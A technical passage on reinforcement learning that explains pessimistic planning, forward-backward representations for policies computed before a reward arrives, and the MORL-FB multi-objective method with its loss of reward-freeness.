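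If model exploitation is a concern in the planning phase, the same inequality suggests planning pessimistically by subtracting λ_K‖σ_K‖ from the reward. Changing dynamics are a bigger problem in this phase than during online learning, because the agent collects no new data that could reveal the change.

### Policies computed before the reward arrives

Forward-backward representations avoid planning when the reward arrives. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. Two networks, F and B, learn to predict how often the agent will later visit each state-action pair. For a new reward R, the agent computes a short vector and acts on it:

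z = average of B(s, a)R(s, a) over recorded data,

π(s) = the action with the largest F(s, a, z) · z.

The product F · z estimates the action's value, because summing predicted visits times rewards gives the total reward. Training has already covered many values of z, so a new task needs only an average and a pass through a network.

The hard optimisation now happens during training, and its error remains unknown. The short vector z also discards information. In a finite MDP with 10,000 state-action pairs, a reward consists of 10,000 numbers. If z has 50 entries, the reward can change within a space of at least 9,950 dimensions without changing the policy. A planner with an accurate model could respond to all of these changes.

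Chen and colleagues tested the method on tasks with several objectives, such as speed and energy use, where the user chooses the weights after training. The original version did poorly, probably because it was trained on random vectors z that had little to do with these objectives. Their modified version, MORL-FB, computes z from small random batches of data and the actual objectives. It outperformed existing multi-objective methods in their experiments. But MORL-FB is no longer reward-free, because it uses the objectives during training and is trained for weighted averages of known rewards.
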